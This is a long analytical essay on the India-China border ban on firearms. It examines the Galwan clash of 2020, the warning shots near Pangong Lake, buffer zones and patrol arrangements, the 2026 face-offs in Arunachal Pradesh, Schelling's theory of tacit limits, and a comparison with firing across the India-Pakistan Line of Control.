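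Most Indian reports say only the Chinese had prepared weapons, but Mohan writes that troops on both sides had metal rods and bamboo poles studded with nails or wrapped in barbed wire. China had an interest in accusing Indian troops of using steel pipes and clubs, but the accusation agrees with Mohan, who had no motive to help China. The evidence that both sides had prepared weapons is therefore fairly good, though it is stronger about the Chinese troops than about the Indian troops.

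India's foreign ministry called the Chinese attack "pre-meditated and planned". The clubs do not prove this, because after the brawls of May a unit might have kept such weapons ready for the next face-off without planning one for 15 June. Each side also accuses the other of using the terrain for an ambush. The Indian citation describes stones coming down from the neighbouring heights, while the PLA Daily reported that Indian troops hid behind cliffs.

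### Why did nobody shoot?

It is unclear whether the Indians at the tents had guns. Jaishankar had said that they did, but The Week (2020) pointed out that the Reuters report cast doubt on this. A relative of one of the soldiers with Babu had talked to two men who were there, and said that the patrol was unarmed. Both accounts could be partly right if the men left their post with rifles and put them aside before approaching the tents, but this is a guess.

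Whether the Indian soldiers had rifles matters for the no-firing rule. If they did, they held their fire while Chinese soldiers beat their comrades to death, which would have taken extraordinary discipline. If they didn't, the important decision came earlier, when someone chose to send them without guns. Zhao did not mention firearms in either of his accounts, so even less is known about the Chinese side.

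The setting could partly explain why neither side fired, even without a rule. A soldier who fired into a crowd on a four-metre ledge at night could easily have hit his own side, and the Chinese, who by the Indian account had far more men there, had little need to shoot. But the fight lasted six hours, which was long enough for soldiers to fetch rifles. Because of the radio calls, officers far from the ledge who had heavier weapons also knew about the fight while it was still going on. Neither army has published the orders those officers gave.

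## Did the rule against opening fire survive after 2020?

Soldiers broke the no-firing rule in September 2020, less than three months after the Galwan clash, when they fired into the air in the hills around Pangong Lake. No further gunfire between the two armies has been reported since then, but they have fought without guns several times, once with several hundred men.

### New orders and the first shots in 45 years

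Within a week of Galwan, ThePrint and other Indian outlets reported that India had changed its rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force. Under the reported change, commanders on the Line of Actual Control (LAC) could allow their men to fire in extraordinary circumstances. The government did not publish the new rules, so the public does not know what counted as extraordinary, though an attack like the one at Galwan presumably did.

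Hu Xijin, then editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, wrote on Twitter that the change in India's orders, if true, seriously violated the agreement. The change didn't violate the text of the 1996 agreement, which forbids opening fire but doesn't regulate what a government tells its commanders. But it did weaken the rule, because soldiers in a face-off can leave their rifles on their shoulders only as long as they believe the other side will do the same, and India had just given the Chinese a reason to doubt that. The new orders may also have discouraged the Chinese from bringing clubs.

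Indian commanders probably had less freedom to open fire than the reports suggested. M.M. Naravane, India's army chief at the time, describes the night of 31 August 2020 in his memoir *Four Stars of Destiny*, excerpts of which the news agency PTI published in 2023. Chinese tanks were climbing toward a pass that Indian troops had just occupied. Naravane had orders not to open fire without clearance from the very top, so he telephoned ministers and advisers to ask what to do. Eventually the defence minister, who had spoken to the prime minister, told him to do whatever he thought appropriate. The Indians did not fire on the tanks. The orders may have treated rifles and artillery differently, but if the army chief had to ask for permission, colonels were probably not free to decide for themselves.

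Indian troops had taken the heights south of Pangong Lake over the previous two days. Indian newspapers later reported, citing unnamed officials, that soldiers fired warning shots during the contest for the heights. Neither government announced the shots at the time.

Both governments did acknowledge the next shots, on 7 September. That night a spokesman for China's Western Theatre Command, which is responsible for the border, said that Indian troops had crossed the LAC near the southern shore and fired warning shots at Chinese border guards who were coming to negotiate. He said this had forced the Chinese to take "countermeasures", which he did not describe. The Indian Army replied the next morning that it had neither crossed the line nor fired. It said Chinese soldiers had tried to close in on an Indian forward position and, when the Indians stood their ground, had fired a few rounds in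 the air to intimidate them. China's foreign ministry said it was the first time since 1975 that gunfire had disturbed the calm on the border.

The public evidence does not show who fired on 7 September. But both accounts describe soldiers shooting close to the line during a confrontation, and the 1996 text makes no exception for shots in the air. Whoever fired therefore broke both the written ban and the practice of not using firearms when patrols meet. Indian newspapers also reported that troops on the northern shore fired between 100 and 200 rounds into the air in the following days, which would mean the 7 September shooting was not an isolated lapse.

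Still, each government accused the other and denied firing. India could have said its new orders allowed firing in such a case, and China could have claimed a right to shoot at intruders. Neither tried to justify firing, which suggests that both still regarded the rule as binding, or at least saw a disadvantage in being the one to break it. The soldiers also kept part of the rule by firing into the air.

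### The Moscow statement and the buffer zones

The two foreign ministers, S. Jaishankar and Wang Yi, met in Moscow on 10 September 2020 and issued a joint statement of five points. They agreed that:

- differences should not become disputes, as their leaders had already agreed
- the troops should keep talking, disengage quickly, keep a proper distance and ease tensions
- both sides would follow all existing border agreements and avoid anything that could escalate matters
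- the existing diplomatic channels would stay open
- once the situation eased, they would speed up work on new confidence-building measures

The statement did not mention gunfire. It renewed the 1996 ban only by reference to "all the existing agreements", and it did not identify who had broken the ban three days earlier. This wording was probably the only way to get a joint text, since the agreements provide no arbiter and the two armies had just accused each other. But it also meant that a breach had no formal consequence for either side.

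No shooting has been reported since then. The ministers' five general sentences probably don't explain this on their own. The ministers had also seen how close their armies had come to a real exchange of fire, and eleven days later their generals agreed to stop sending more troops to the front line.

Physical separation changed the situation on the ground. Between July 2020 and September 2022, the two armies pulled back in stages from Galwan, both shores of Pangong Lake, and Gogra and Hot Springs farther north, leaving strips between them that neither would patrol. The strip on the lake's northern shore was several kilometres long. Singh told parliament in February 2021 that the halt to patrols there was temporary and would last until the two sides agreed on how to resume them.

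A buffer zone is a cruder tool than a ban on firing, but it has the advantage of keeping soldiers from meeting, whereas the ban only governs their behaviour once they are face to face. It also settles where to start measuring two kilometres, which the 1996 agreement never did, because commanders agree on the limits of each strip by name and landmark. However, because soldiers do not meet inside these strips, nobody there could keep or break the no-firing rule, so several quiet years there are not evidence that the rule worked.

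In exchange for the quiet, India lost access to some of the places it used to patrol. In a paper for a police conference in January 2023, a senior officer in Ladakh wrote that Indian forces no longer had a presence at 26 of the 65 patrolling points in eastern Ladakh, partly because they had stopped patrolling there. Opposition politicians called this a loss of land, but the government denied giving any up.

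### Fights without guns, 2021 to 2022

The buffers covered only parts of Ladakh, and patrols continued to meet elsewhere. On 20 January 2021, soldiers scuffled at Naku La, on the border of Sikkim. The Indian Army called it a minor face-off and said local commanders had resolved it.

The largest known fight since Galwan took place on 9 December 2022 at Yangtse, a high ridge in the Tawang district of Arunachal Pradesh. Four days later, Singh told parliament that Chinese troops had tried to cross the LAC and change the status quo, and that Indian soldiers had stopped them in a scuffle and forced them back. He said a few soldiers on each side were injured, but no Indian soldier was killed or seriously hurt. The Chinese army said its troops were on a routine patrol on their own side when Indian troops illegally crossed the line and blocked them. According to Indian press reports, several hundred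 Chinese soldiers came up the slope with spiked clubs, and at least six injured Indian soldiers went to hospital.

Neither government reported any shots at Yangtse. As at Galwan, the soldiers obeyed the rule against gunfire but broke the ban on using force. Local commanders then followed the agreed procedure and held a flag meeting on 11 December.

Yangtse is the best recorded test of the 2020 orders, which permitted firing in extraordinary cases. Several hundred men with spiked clubs would seem to qualify, if anything short of gunfire from the other side does. Either the officer on the ridge had no authority to permit firing, or he had it and saw no need to use it. Both possibilities suggest that the old practice was still stronger than the new permission. But the fight was much less deadly than Galwan, so he may never have faced the choice the orders were written for.

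The public learned of some other fights only by accident. At an Indian Army award ceremony in January 2024, officers read out citations for men who had fought off Chinese soldiers at close quarters in at least two clashes between September 2021 and November 2022. Neither government had announced these clashes. Armies can evidently keep a brawl on this border quiet for a year or more, and China took eight months to confirm any of its dead from Galwan. A gunshot would probably be harder to hide, but the two governments' silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

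### Patrols by arrangement, 2024 to 2025

On 21 October 2024 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that the two countries had agreed on patrolling arrangements for the places in Ladakh where their troops still blocked each other. These were Depsang, where the Chinese had camped in 2013, and Demchok, in the south. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Xi Jinping endorsed the deal two days later in Kazan, Russia. Within about ten days the soldiers took down their forward tents and sheds, and patrols resumed in November.

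The governments did not publish the text. According to Indian press reports, each side tells the other in advance when a patrol is going out, and patrols are small. If that is right, the arrangement applies at an earlier stage than any of the five older agreements, because advance notice lets patrols avoid meeting without either side accepting the other's map. The 2005 protocol, for example, sets out what two patrols should do after they have met.

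In December 2024, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told parliament that the disengagement in eastern Ladakh was complete. He named three principles for the border, including that both sides must fully abide by past agreements. The buffer zones remained, so the temporary halt to patrols there continued after the emergency ended.

Relations warmed in 2025. Wang visited Delhi in August, Modi went to China at the end of the month for the first time in seven years, and direct flights resumed in the autumn. At the August talks, the two governments agreed to set up meetings between generals for the eastern and middle parts of the border. Until then, such meetings had existed only for Ladakh. The next trouble came in the east, before those generals had met.

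### Taksing, 2026

Taksing is a remote village in the Upper Subansiri district of Arunachal Pradesh. In July 2026 a local residents' group, the Nah Welfare Society, complained that the Chinese army had been expanding its activity nearby for 15 years. The state's home minister dismissed the allegations, as The New Indian Express' *'Social media rumours'* (2026) reports.

A more specific account followed in August. AsiaOne's *India says border peace critical to ties with China* (2026), a Reuters story, relays ThePrint's report that Indian and Chinese patrols came face to face near Taksing in late July, 2.5 kilometres inside territory that India controls. The Chinese withdrew but returned in early August and pitched a couple of tents. A spokesperson for India's defence ministry called the reports "unsubstantiated and uncorroborated". India's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied them,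 but warned that the state of the border would affect the whole relationship. China's foreign ministry said the border was "generally stable".

The Chinese phrase is less reassuring than it sounds, because China's foreign ministry described the border in similar terms in December 2022, four days after the fight at Yangtse.

Larger claims also circulated, including one that Chinese troops had advanced 60 kilometres into the state. Kiren Rijiju, a national government minister, rejected that claim and blamed "confusion" over the undemarcated border, according to Hindustan Times' *Confusion at Arunachal Pradesh arises as border with China not demarcated* (2026).

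On 25 August 2026 the two countries' special representatives agreed to add two meeting points for generals and two military hotlines, in the eastern and middle sectors. The eastern sector's generals met for the first time on 6 September at Wacha, on the Indian side, and again the next day at Damai, on the Chinese side. This gave the armies a higher-level channel for local incidents, according to an unnamed source in *India, China hold first eastern-sector Corps Commander talks over two days* (Rana, 2026). In 2020 the equivalent meeting in Ladakh came only after a month of brawls, and the fight at Galwan followed nine days later. The 2026 meeting also came only after trouble had started, but the generals had a standing arrangement to use.

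The face-offs continued after the September talks. On 22 October Shatrujeet Singh Kapoor, head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, the paramilitary force that guards the line with the army, told his men that face-offs had taken place at several locations in Arunachal Pradesh in recent days and were continuing. He added that a new commando unit had shown its capabilities in them. Mithun MK notes in *ITBP Chief Confirms Ongoing China Face-Offs In Arunachal* (2026) that this was the force's first public acknowledgement of the face-offs since July.

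Other Indian sources quickly played down Kapoor's remarks. In IANS's *'No specific incident'* (2026), unnamed sources said he was talking about routine preparedness, which is hard to reconcile with his words as quoted in the same article. Sanjay Kulkarni, the retired general, went further in IANS's *Army veteran questions context of ITBP chief's remarks on 'border clashes'* (2026). He did not think "any kind of altercation happened" and attributed the matter to normal differences over where to patrol. Kapoor was in charge of men on the spot and Kulkarni was not, so Kapoor is the better witness to whether the face-offs happened. But Kapoor left room for doubt about whether anyone threw a punch, since commandos can demonstrate their capabilities either by fighting or by climbing quickly to a pass and standing there.

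### Were there blows, injuries or shots in 2026?

No confirmed report of blows, injuries or gunfire in the 2026 face-offs is known. Kapoor, the two governments, the residents' group and Reuters' version of ThePrint's account all mentioned none.

One news report describes a fight, but it is based on rumour. *(影) 中印邊境最新對峙衝突影像曝光！ 解放軍慘遭狼牙棒圍毆 士兵遭俘虜* (楊, 2026), on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, repeats claims posted on the social network X that soldiers had beaten each other with sticks on 24 October and that each side had taken prisoners. The posts included videos, but the article does not establish where or when they were filmed, and some of the people posting were openly enjoying themselves.

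It circulated alongside a good deal of fabricated material. According to IANS's *Indian Army debunks claims of Pakistan-linked account about Chinese soldiers in Arunachal* (2026), the Indian Army traced a clip supposedly showing Chinese troops searching Indian soldiers to a counter-terrorism drill held that May in Bengaluru, in southern India. A Malayalam-language fact check by the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) disputed another video, said to show the capture of an Indian soldier. In November the army also rejected stories of a Chinese advance and blamed accounts sponsored by Pakistan, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian Army debunks ‘unsubstantiated, false’ claims of Chinese troops advancing* (2026). The army has an interest in such denials, but others can at least check its specific claim about the Bengaluru drill.

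Even in the posts that Newtalk collected, people insisted that nobody had used guns, artillery or drones. They could have invented any battle or relabeled any footage, but they described one fought with sticks. By 2026 the public expected a clash on this border to look like that.

The generals of the eastern sector met again in November. The talks lasted nearly ten days, included an Indian foreign ministry official, and aimed to calm the border before winter, according to Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026). A source said that "de-escalation was visible" on the ground (Bhattacharjya, *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions*, 2026). India's foreign ministry said only that the generals had discussed border management and outstanding issues, and that such meetings were meant to prevent "any escalations" (IANS,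 *India, China held talks in eastern sector recently*, 2026). The next day China's defence ministry again called the border generally stable and repeated that the area was Chinese territory (Li, *China-India border situation ‘remains generally stable’*, 2026).

Neither government announced a withdrawal. In early December, villagers near Taksing were still saying that Chinese troops had occupied their grazing grounds and kept them from fetching their yaks. In *‘We Want To Take Our Land Back’*, Mehta (2026) attributes the claims to the BBC and calls them unverified.

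On the evidence available, the two armies kept the ban on firing. If the reports from Taksing are right, the rules under strain in 2026 were those on conduct in a face-off. The 2005 protocol requires both patrols to return to their bases, and pitching tents in the same place a week or so later defeats the purpose of that rule. The protocol also forbids marks at the site of a face-off, but Bhattacharjya says local people had been finding Chinese graffiti since July.

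### What is left of the rule

The written rule is unchanged. Either country could have left the 1996 agreement with six months' notice at any point since the Galwan clash, but neither did. Both still cite the border agreements whenever they accuse each other of wrongdoing. Such statements are easy to make, but they mean that neither government has claimed the right to shoot.

The practice of not firing resumed after the shots of 2020 and has lasted through at least one large fight, but it may be less secure than before. No report has emerged that India withdrew its orders of June 2020, so an Indian commander may still have permission to open fire, which the agreement forbids, and a Chinese commander has to plan for that. In Ladakh, buffer zones and notice of patrols now also help prevent gunfire by keeping soldiers apart, and in the east, generals now meet when soldiers come into contact.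 It is therefore hard to say how much of the absence of gunfire since September 2020 is due to soldiers choosing not to fire.

No soldier is known to have died by gunfire in a clash between the two armies since October 1975. Not killing with guns is the oldest part of the restraint and the only part that both sides have kept without a break. The soldiers who fired in 2020 broke the agreement, but by every published account they did not shoot to kill.

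## Did the rule keep the fighting from escalating?

Soon after the Galwan clash, Liu wrote that without the 1996 agreement's ban on firearms, "the bloodshed could only be far more significant". Boehlefeld (2020), in *Sticks and Stones*, calls the border agreements largely successful in preventing conventional conflict. Even South Asia Monitor's *Galwan's Lesson For India*, which mostly criticizes the agreements, accepts that they prevented escalation.

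This view combines two claims. The first is that holding fire kept the fight small, which is hard to doubt, since rifles kill faster than clubs and a firefight can draw in artillery from kilometres away. The second is that soldiers held their fire because of the no-firing rule, which is true only if, without the rule, someone at Galwan would have fired or ordered others to fire.

The long quiet before 2020 does not show that the rule kept the fighting from escalating. The measures of 1993, 1996 and 2013 account "in part" for the absence of deaths and shots since 1975, according to an article excerpted by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. But the first of those measures came 18 years into the quiet. A better argument would require explaining how such a rule could work in the middle of a fight and comparing Galwan with other cases.

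### A limit that nobody has to measure

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) provided such an account in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked how enemies who can barely negotiate, or cannot negotiate at all, might still settle on limits to a war. He began with puzzles, including one that asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if no place or time had been arranged. Most respondents chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

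In another puzzle, two rival commanders each had to draw a line on a map for their troops to hold. They could not talk, and their troops would fight unless the lines matched. Twenty-eight players drew the line along the map's only river. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. A road would have served just as well in principle, but the map had several, so no player could be sure which one the other would pick.

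Schelling concluded that a limit reached with little or no discussion has to differ from the alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives the two sides nothing obvious to settle on. His main example was poison gas, which the main powers fighting in Europe did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Two sides can settle on "no gas" without having to agree on how much may be used, where and against whom, as they would with "some gas".

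"No shots" is the same sort of limit. A soldier in the dark may not know where the Line of Actual Control (LAC) runs or understand what the men opposite are shouting, but he can tell whether anyone has fired. The practice of not firing when patrols meet is clearer than the written ban, which applies within two kilometres of the LAC, because soldiers can follow it without a map.

The agreements forbid all force, but in a face-off the limit in practice becomes one of degree, "not too much force". If soldiers tolerate a shove, they may also tolerate a harder shove, and then a stone. The incidents since 2013 roughly followed this course. Gokhale describes confrontations that grew in scope and scale, with stone-throwing and then attacks with nail-studded clubs. No step differed enough from the one before to clearly end the understanding. Over the same years, nobody is known to have fired a gun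 until September 2020.

Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from Schelling's later book, *Arms and Influence*. In the book, Schelling compared limited war to street gangs that "agree" to fight with fists and stones but not with knives or guns, and not to call in outside help. Galwan was similar, except that the fighters there did call for help and kept only the limit on guns.

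Schelling's account also suggests why men who are losing might still hold their fire. He argues that a side may accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break a rule, because once it is broken nobody can be sure of finding another in time to stop the conflict from widening. An officer who had let his men shoot on 15 June could not have told the Chinese where the shooting would stop.

The rule's clarity also makes a breach more alarming. When soldiers fired into the air near Pangong Lake in September 2020, they hurt nobody, but the two sides were competing for the heights with tanks nearby. The Lowy Institute's *The Crisis after the Crisis* quotes the head of India's Northern Command as later saying of the crisis that "we were absolutely on the brink" of war. Schelling's worry about broken rules did not come true there. The two armies seem to have fallen back on another difference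 in kind, between firing into the air and firing at people.

Schelling's theory doesn't guarantee that two enemies will recognise the same limit. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, a chapter in a history of strategic thought, objects that his model of bargaining assumes a shared process for reaching agreements. India and China had one by 2020, with flag meetings, a written text and decades of practice, so the objection has less force here than in most wars. But it still means that Schelling's argument makes the rule a plausible cause of restraint without showing that it was one.

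### The same two armies in 1967

The obvious comparison is the fighting at Nathu La in 1967, which also began with soldiers shoving each other over a structure one side was building on disputed ground. There was no rule against firing then, and the fighting grew into an artillery battle.

But the rule was far from the only difference. The 1967 fighting came five years after a war between the two countries. They had no ambassadors in each other's capitals, their generals had no settled procedure for talking, and only China had tested a nuclear weapon. The troops at Nathu La faced each other from bunkers with machine guns already in place, while those at Galwan met on a riverbank with their heavy weapons somewhere behind them.

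The stand-off at Sumdorong Chu in 1986–87 makes it harder to credit the treaty, because it passed without a shot a decade before the ban. The 1967 battles suggest that border confrontations can escalate without a rule against gunfire, but Sumdorong Chu shows that they don't always do so.

Comparing the years before and after 1996 does not help much either, because gunfire between the two armies killed nobody from 1976 to 1996 or from 1996 to 2020. The rule may have kept deaths at zero as patrols met more often, but the count would be the same if the rule had done nothing.

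### Nuclear-armed rivals who do shoot

The Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between Indian and Pakistani forces, is a better test because the amount of gunfire there has varied greatly. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and for long periods their soldiers have shot at each other nearly every day.

In November 2003 India and Pakistan agreed on a ceasefire along the Line of Control, and for some years it mostly held. *Violations of Ceasefire Agreement* (Ministry of Home Affairs, India, 2012) lists eight violations there from January to early May 2012. The ceasefire then eroded. India's Ministry of Defence (2014) reported 347 violations for 2013 and 545 for 2014 up to November, though these totals also include the neighbouring stretch of international border.

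By the end of the decade little of the ceasefire was left. India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Ceasefire Violation and Terrorist Attacks* (2021) gives these figures for the Indian side:

| Year | Violations by Pakistan | Civilians killed | Security personnel killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,140 | 30 | 29 |
| 2019 | 3,479 | 18 | 19 |
| 2020 | 5,133 | 22 | 24 |

These figures come from one side and count only Pakistani firing. Pakistan's foreign ministry accused India of at least 2,729 violations in 2020, up to November, and said they had killed 21 civilians. Whichever count is more accurate, gunfire across the Line of Control killed more Indian soldiers that year than Chinese troops did with clubs at Galwan, though the deaths were spread over many months and drew much less attention.

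On 25 February 2021 the Indian and Pakistani armies announced that they would again strictly observe their ceasefire, and the firing almost stopped. India's government reported six violations in about the next five months, according to Free Press Journal's *Only 6 ceasefire violations recorded at LoC and IB after India-Pakistan truce* (2021), compared with about 14 a day in 2020. In August 2023 a minister put the total since the truce at three, with no shelling, according to Kashmir Observer's *24 Soldiers Died In Ceasefire Violations By Pakistan In 2020* (2023). The later figure is lower, probably because it covers only the Line of Control and not the international border.

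Such a steep fall right after an announcement is better evidence than anything from the Chinese border that an agreement not to fire can change what soldiers do. It is also evidence of how much such an agreement depends on the governments behind it. The armies stopped firing that February when both governments decided they wanted quiet, although the rifles and terrain had not changed, so they had evidently been able to stop all along.

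The truce broke down in the next crisis. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Soldiers were soon exchanging small-arms fire across the Line of Control, according to CISAC's *Operation Sindoor and the Evolution of India's Military Strategy Against Pakistan*. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries then fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery. India's defence ministry said on 8 May that Pakistani shelling had killed 16 civilians (statement reprinted in Vayu Aerospace's *Operation Sindoor (8-11 May 2025)*). Fewer than 200 people appear to have died on both sides combined, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), which found that fighting along the line was a major source of casualties.

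The fighting ended on 10 May, when the two armies' directors of military operations reached an agreement by hotline after diplomacy that involved the United States. Shooting on the Line of Control has since been sporadic. In July 2026 Indian troops fired at what they took to be infiltrators in Rajouri district. Somebody on the other side fired back, and the exchange lasted about 90 minutes without casualties (Free Press Journal's *Indian Army Opens Fire After Suspicious Movement Along Rajouri LoC*). In another incident, Indian troops fired about two dozen rounds at suspicious movement in Poonch (Free Press Journal's *Army Fires Two Dozen Rounds After Suspicious Movement Along LoC*).

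Ninety minutes of shooting in Rajouri was a short news item, but on the Chinese border it would be an international crisis. A shot is an unmistakable signal only where shots are rare, and the Indian and Pakistani armies have fired across the Line of Control so often that a shot there stopped being one years ago. This fits Schelling's argument, but it also weakens the idea that a single shot at Galwan would have led to war, since India and Pakistan have had thousands of firing incidents a year without going to war.

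The two frontiers differ in more than their rules. Armed militants cross the Line of Control, so Indian soldiers there have reason to shoot at movement in the dark, and Indian officers have long accused Pakistani troops of firing to cover the crossings. Many posts are permanent and within range of one another, with villages in between. India and Pakistan have also fought several wars over Kashmir. Soldiers have fired across the Line of Control even though India and Pakistan marked it on agreed maps in 1972. India and China have never agreed where the LAC runs, which on its own would suggest more shooting there.

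### Other reasons to hold fire

Outsiders most often credit nuclear weapons with keeping the fighting from escalating. Boehlefeld argues that these weapons make governments wary of even limited wars, which might spiral out of control. She doubts that this caution is reliable, because each side's defensive moves look offensive to the other, armies tend to prefer attack, and commanders in a crisis know little about what is happening. As an example of such a spiral, she cites India's new road toward its northernmost base and China's tents and trenches.

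This caution could explain why neither government turned Galwan into a war, but not why the soldiers used clubs instead of rifles. India and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, and their troops still shoot at each other. Soviet and Chinese troops did the same in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons may even make small fights more likely, because if both sides feel sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can take more risks at lower levels. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, finds this pattern in 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers. Both sides took part in a conventional exchange because they believed they could control it.

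The dates don't fit a nuclear explanation well either. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and had no declared arsenal until 1998, so India and China had little nuclear balance for most of the first two decades of quiet. Boehlefeld counts the quiet from 1967, overlooking the four Indians shot dead in 1975.

Terrain and supply problems made a large war on this border difficult, but they did not stop soldiers from shooting. The armies used artillery at Nathu La, and the patrol of 1975 came under fire at more than 5,000 metres. In late 2023, according to Gokhale, each side still had more than 50,000 troops in the Western sector, and at Depsang and Demchok the two forces stood close together with armour and artillery. Neither side fired, although roads had by then solved much of the supply problem.

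Orders from the capitals probably mattered a great deal. Their effect is hard to separate from the rule's, since a treaty reaches a soldier only through his orders, but a government can also order restraint without a treaty. In 2020 India matched China's build-up in Ladakh but did not exceed it, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #264*. No agreement required this, because the two countries had never set the force ceilings they promised each other in 1996. India limited its troop numbers as a matter of policy, and it might have limited gunfire for the same reason.

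That leaves the simplest explanation, that neither government wanted a war. By Gokhale's account, India needed a quiet border in the early 1990s to develop its economy. China had just faced unrest in Tibet, and its leaders feared that after the Soviet collapse the West would try to subvert them next. These motives would explain both why the two governments signed agreements and why they restrained their armies, in which case the agreements themselves might have added nothing to the restraint.

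### Did the rule cause restraint or record it?

Schelling was sceptical about giving treaties the credit for restraint. The European powers of the Second World War had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas in war, but he wrote in *Arms and Influence* that this "does not itself explain" why they did not use gas. He thought they refrained because the enemy could retaliate with gas, and that the protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose to.

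The 1996 agreement recorded a restraint that had already lasted 21 years, so the agreement clearly did not start it.

That explanation is less convincing for the years after 2007–08, when the shared motives weakened. China became richer and stronger relative to India, its patrols moved forward, and encounters turned violent. If the restraint had only reflected good relations, it should have weakened with them. The general ban on force did weaken, but the rule against gunfire held, even on the night when 20 Indians died. It may have held because it was a written rule that officers on both sides had been teaching for a generation, or because both sides feared what a firefight would lead to, which they would have done without a treaty.

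Writing a habit down can also change it. A new battalion in Ladakh can be given its predecessor's orders before it has learned its predecessor's habits. A colonel can tell frightened soldiers that the Chinese are under the same rule, which makes it easier to hold fire because soldiers can bear to do so only if the other side is likely to do the same. After Galwan, India's foreign minister cited the agreements of 1996 and 2005 to explain why the soldiers had not used their guns. He had good reason to look for a respectable explanation, but an unwritten custom would have been much harder to defend to an angry public.

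Habits also grow stronger with age. Schelling quotes President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1964 that no nation had used an atomic weapon in war for "nineteen peril-filled years", and remarks that the nineteen years were themselves part of the reason. On the Himalayan border, the equivalent count had reached 45 years by 2020. The Stimson Center's study of the 2025 conflict leaves Galwan out of its list of serious, deadly hostilities between nuclear-armed states, noting that nobody used firearms there. If outside specialists put the clash in a different category for that reason, ministers in Delhi and Beijing could have done so too, and that would have made it easier for them to stop.

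### The case against the agreements

Critics judge the agreements by the years from 2013 on, when patrols clashed increasingly often even though the rules were more extensive than ever. Shivshankar Menon, who had steered the first agreement, wrote in 2021 that face-offs had been "handled quietly and managed smoothly before 2012" and had since become more frequent and more public. South Asia Monitor complains that the agreements restricted firearms "without preventing violence", which gave an advantage to the side more willing to push.

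Gokhale attributes the decline to the loss of parity between the two armies. While they were roughly equal, each knew the other's patrol routes, avoided contact where it could, and did not set up new positions in disputed pockets. Better roads then let the Chinese army block Indian patrols in places those patrols had long visited, including Depsang, Demchok and Galwan. He thinks the two governments managed the symptoms and let the risk grow, while the line remained unclear and neither side cut its forces.

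None of this necessarily counts against the no-firing rule, because limiting the violence of face-offs is a different task from preventing them. Article VI of the 1996 agreement could not have stopped two patrols from walking into the same valley. The promises to clarify the line and reduce forces might have done so, had India and China kept them.

The reply has two weaknesses. Each face-off requires frightened soldiers with rifles to decide not to fire, so frequent violent face-offs put more strain on the rule. The limit on violence was also high, since it allowed at least 24 deaths in one night, and families of the dead could fairly question whether the fighting had been contained.

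### How much can one case show?

The evidence goes a little beyond Galwan. Patrols have met on this border for decades, and hundreds of men fought at Yangtse in 2022 without a reported shot. But these episodes are not independent, because they involve the same two armies, the same habit of restraint and the same fear of war. The tenth quiet face-off therefore adds much less evidence than the first. Isolating the rule's effect would require a comparison with face-offs under present conditions but without the rule, and none of these episodes fits that description. Shooting did break out in 1967 and on the Line of Control, but those cases differ in too many other ways to provide the comparison.

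We can be confident that the absence of gunfire kept Galwan from becoming a larger battle, and fairly confident that a clear line between shooting and not shooting helped both sides stop. The written agreement may have made the difference that night, but the habit of not shooting was older than the agreement and might have been enough on its own.

Better evidence probably exists in officers' logs, which neither army has released. Officers heard the radio calls from the ledge during the fight, and some of them must have considered sending men with rifles and permission to fire. If the logs show that someone asked to do this and was refused because of the 1996 agreement, the case that the rule prevented escalation would be strong. If they show that nobody thought of the agreement, habit and fear would have to explain most of the restraint.

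## Did the rule push the conflict toward other means?

South Asia Monitor argues that the Chinese army has learned to stay "below the firearms threshold while steadily shifting operational realities". On this view, the no-firing rule shifted the conflict to other means, first clubs and then tents, roads and robots, without reducing it.

Two rivals with an unsettled border will compete by many means, whether or not their soldiers are allowed to shoot. A change of method counts as displacement only if they would have used the new method less without the rule against gunfire.

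Nobody can observe what would have happened after 1996 without the rule, so the evidence has to be indirect. The rule probably did not cause the use of a method that was already common before 1996, or one that China or India also uses against rivals with whom it has no such rule. A weapon that is useful only where nobody shoots is better evidence that the rule pushed the conflict toward other means. It doesn't matter here whether soldiers held their fire because of the treaty or the older habit, since either would leave them needing something else to fight with.

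### Clubs, blades and trained brawlers

Hand weapons are the clearest case of the rule pushing the conflict toward other means. Before the fight at Galwan, someone had studded clubs with nails. Preparing such weapons made sense only if both sides were likely to hold their fire, because infantrymen who expect rifle fire spread out and take cover, and a man who walks toward them with a club will probably die before he can use it.

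The rule seems to explain the use of clubs at Galwan. There are no similar reports from the Line of Control, where Indian and Pakistani soldiers shoot at each other. Trench raiders in the First World War also carried homemade spiked clubs, but they did so because clubs were quiet, and the men at Galwan had no need for quiet.

Photographs from September 2020 are even better evidence. Indian news outlets published them the day after the warning shots near Pangong Lake. The unnamed officials who supplied them said they showed Chinese soldiers close to an Indian position. The men were holding poles with long blades at the end and had rifles on their shoulders. China did not confirm the pictures. If the pictures are genuine, the soldiers brought bladed poles as well as guns, presumably because they did not expect to use the guns.

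India also prepared for more brawls. Soon after Galwan, Indian newspapers reported that the army was sending body protectors and riot shields to Ladakh. In October 2021 a small Indian company, Apastron, showed the news agency ANI a trident, a spiked rod and a glove that gave electric shocks. Its technology chief said the security forces had asked for non-lethal weapons after Chinese soldiers used electric devices at Galwan. He tied the request directly to the clash, but his company was selling the weapons, and it is unclear whether the army ever issued any. In 2022 the news agency PTI reported that the Indo-Tibetan Border Police was teaching its men a new course in unarmed combat, with moves from judo, karate and krav maga.

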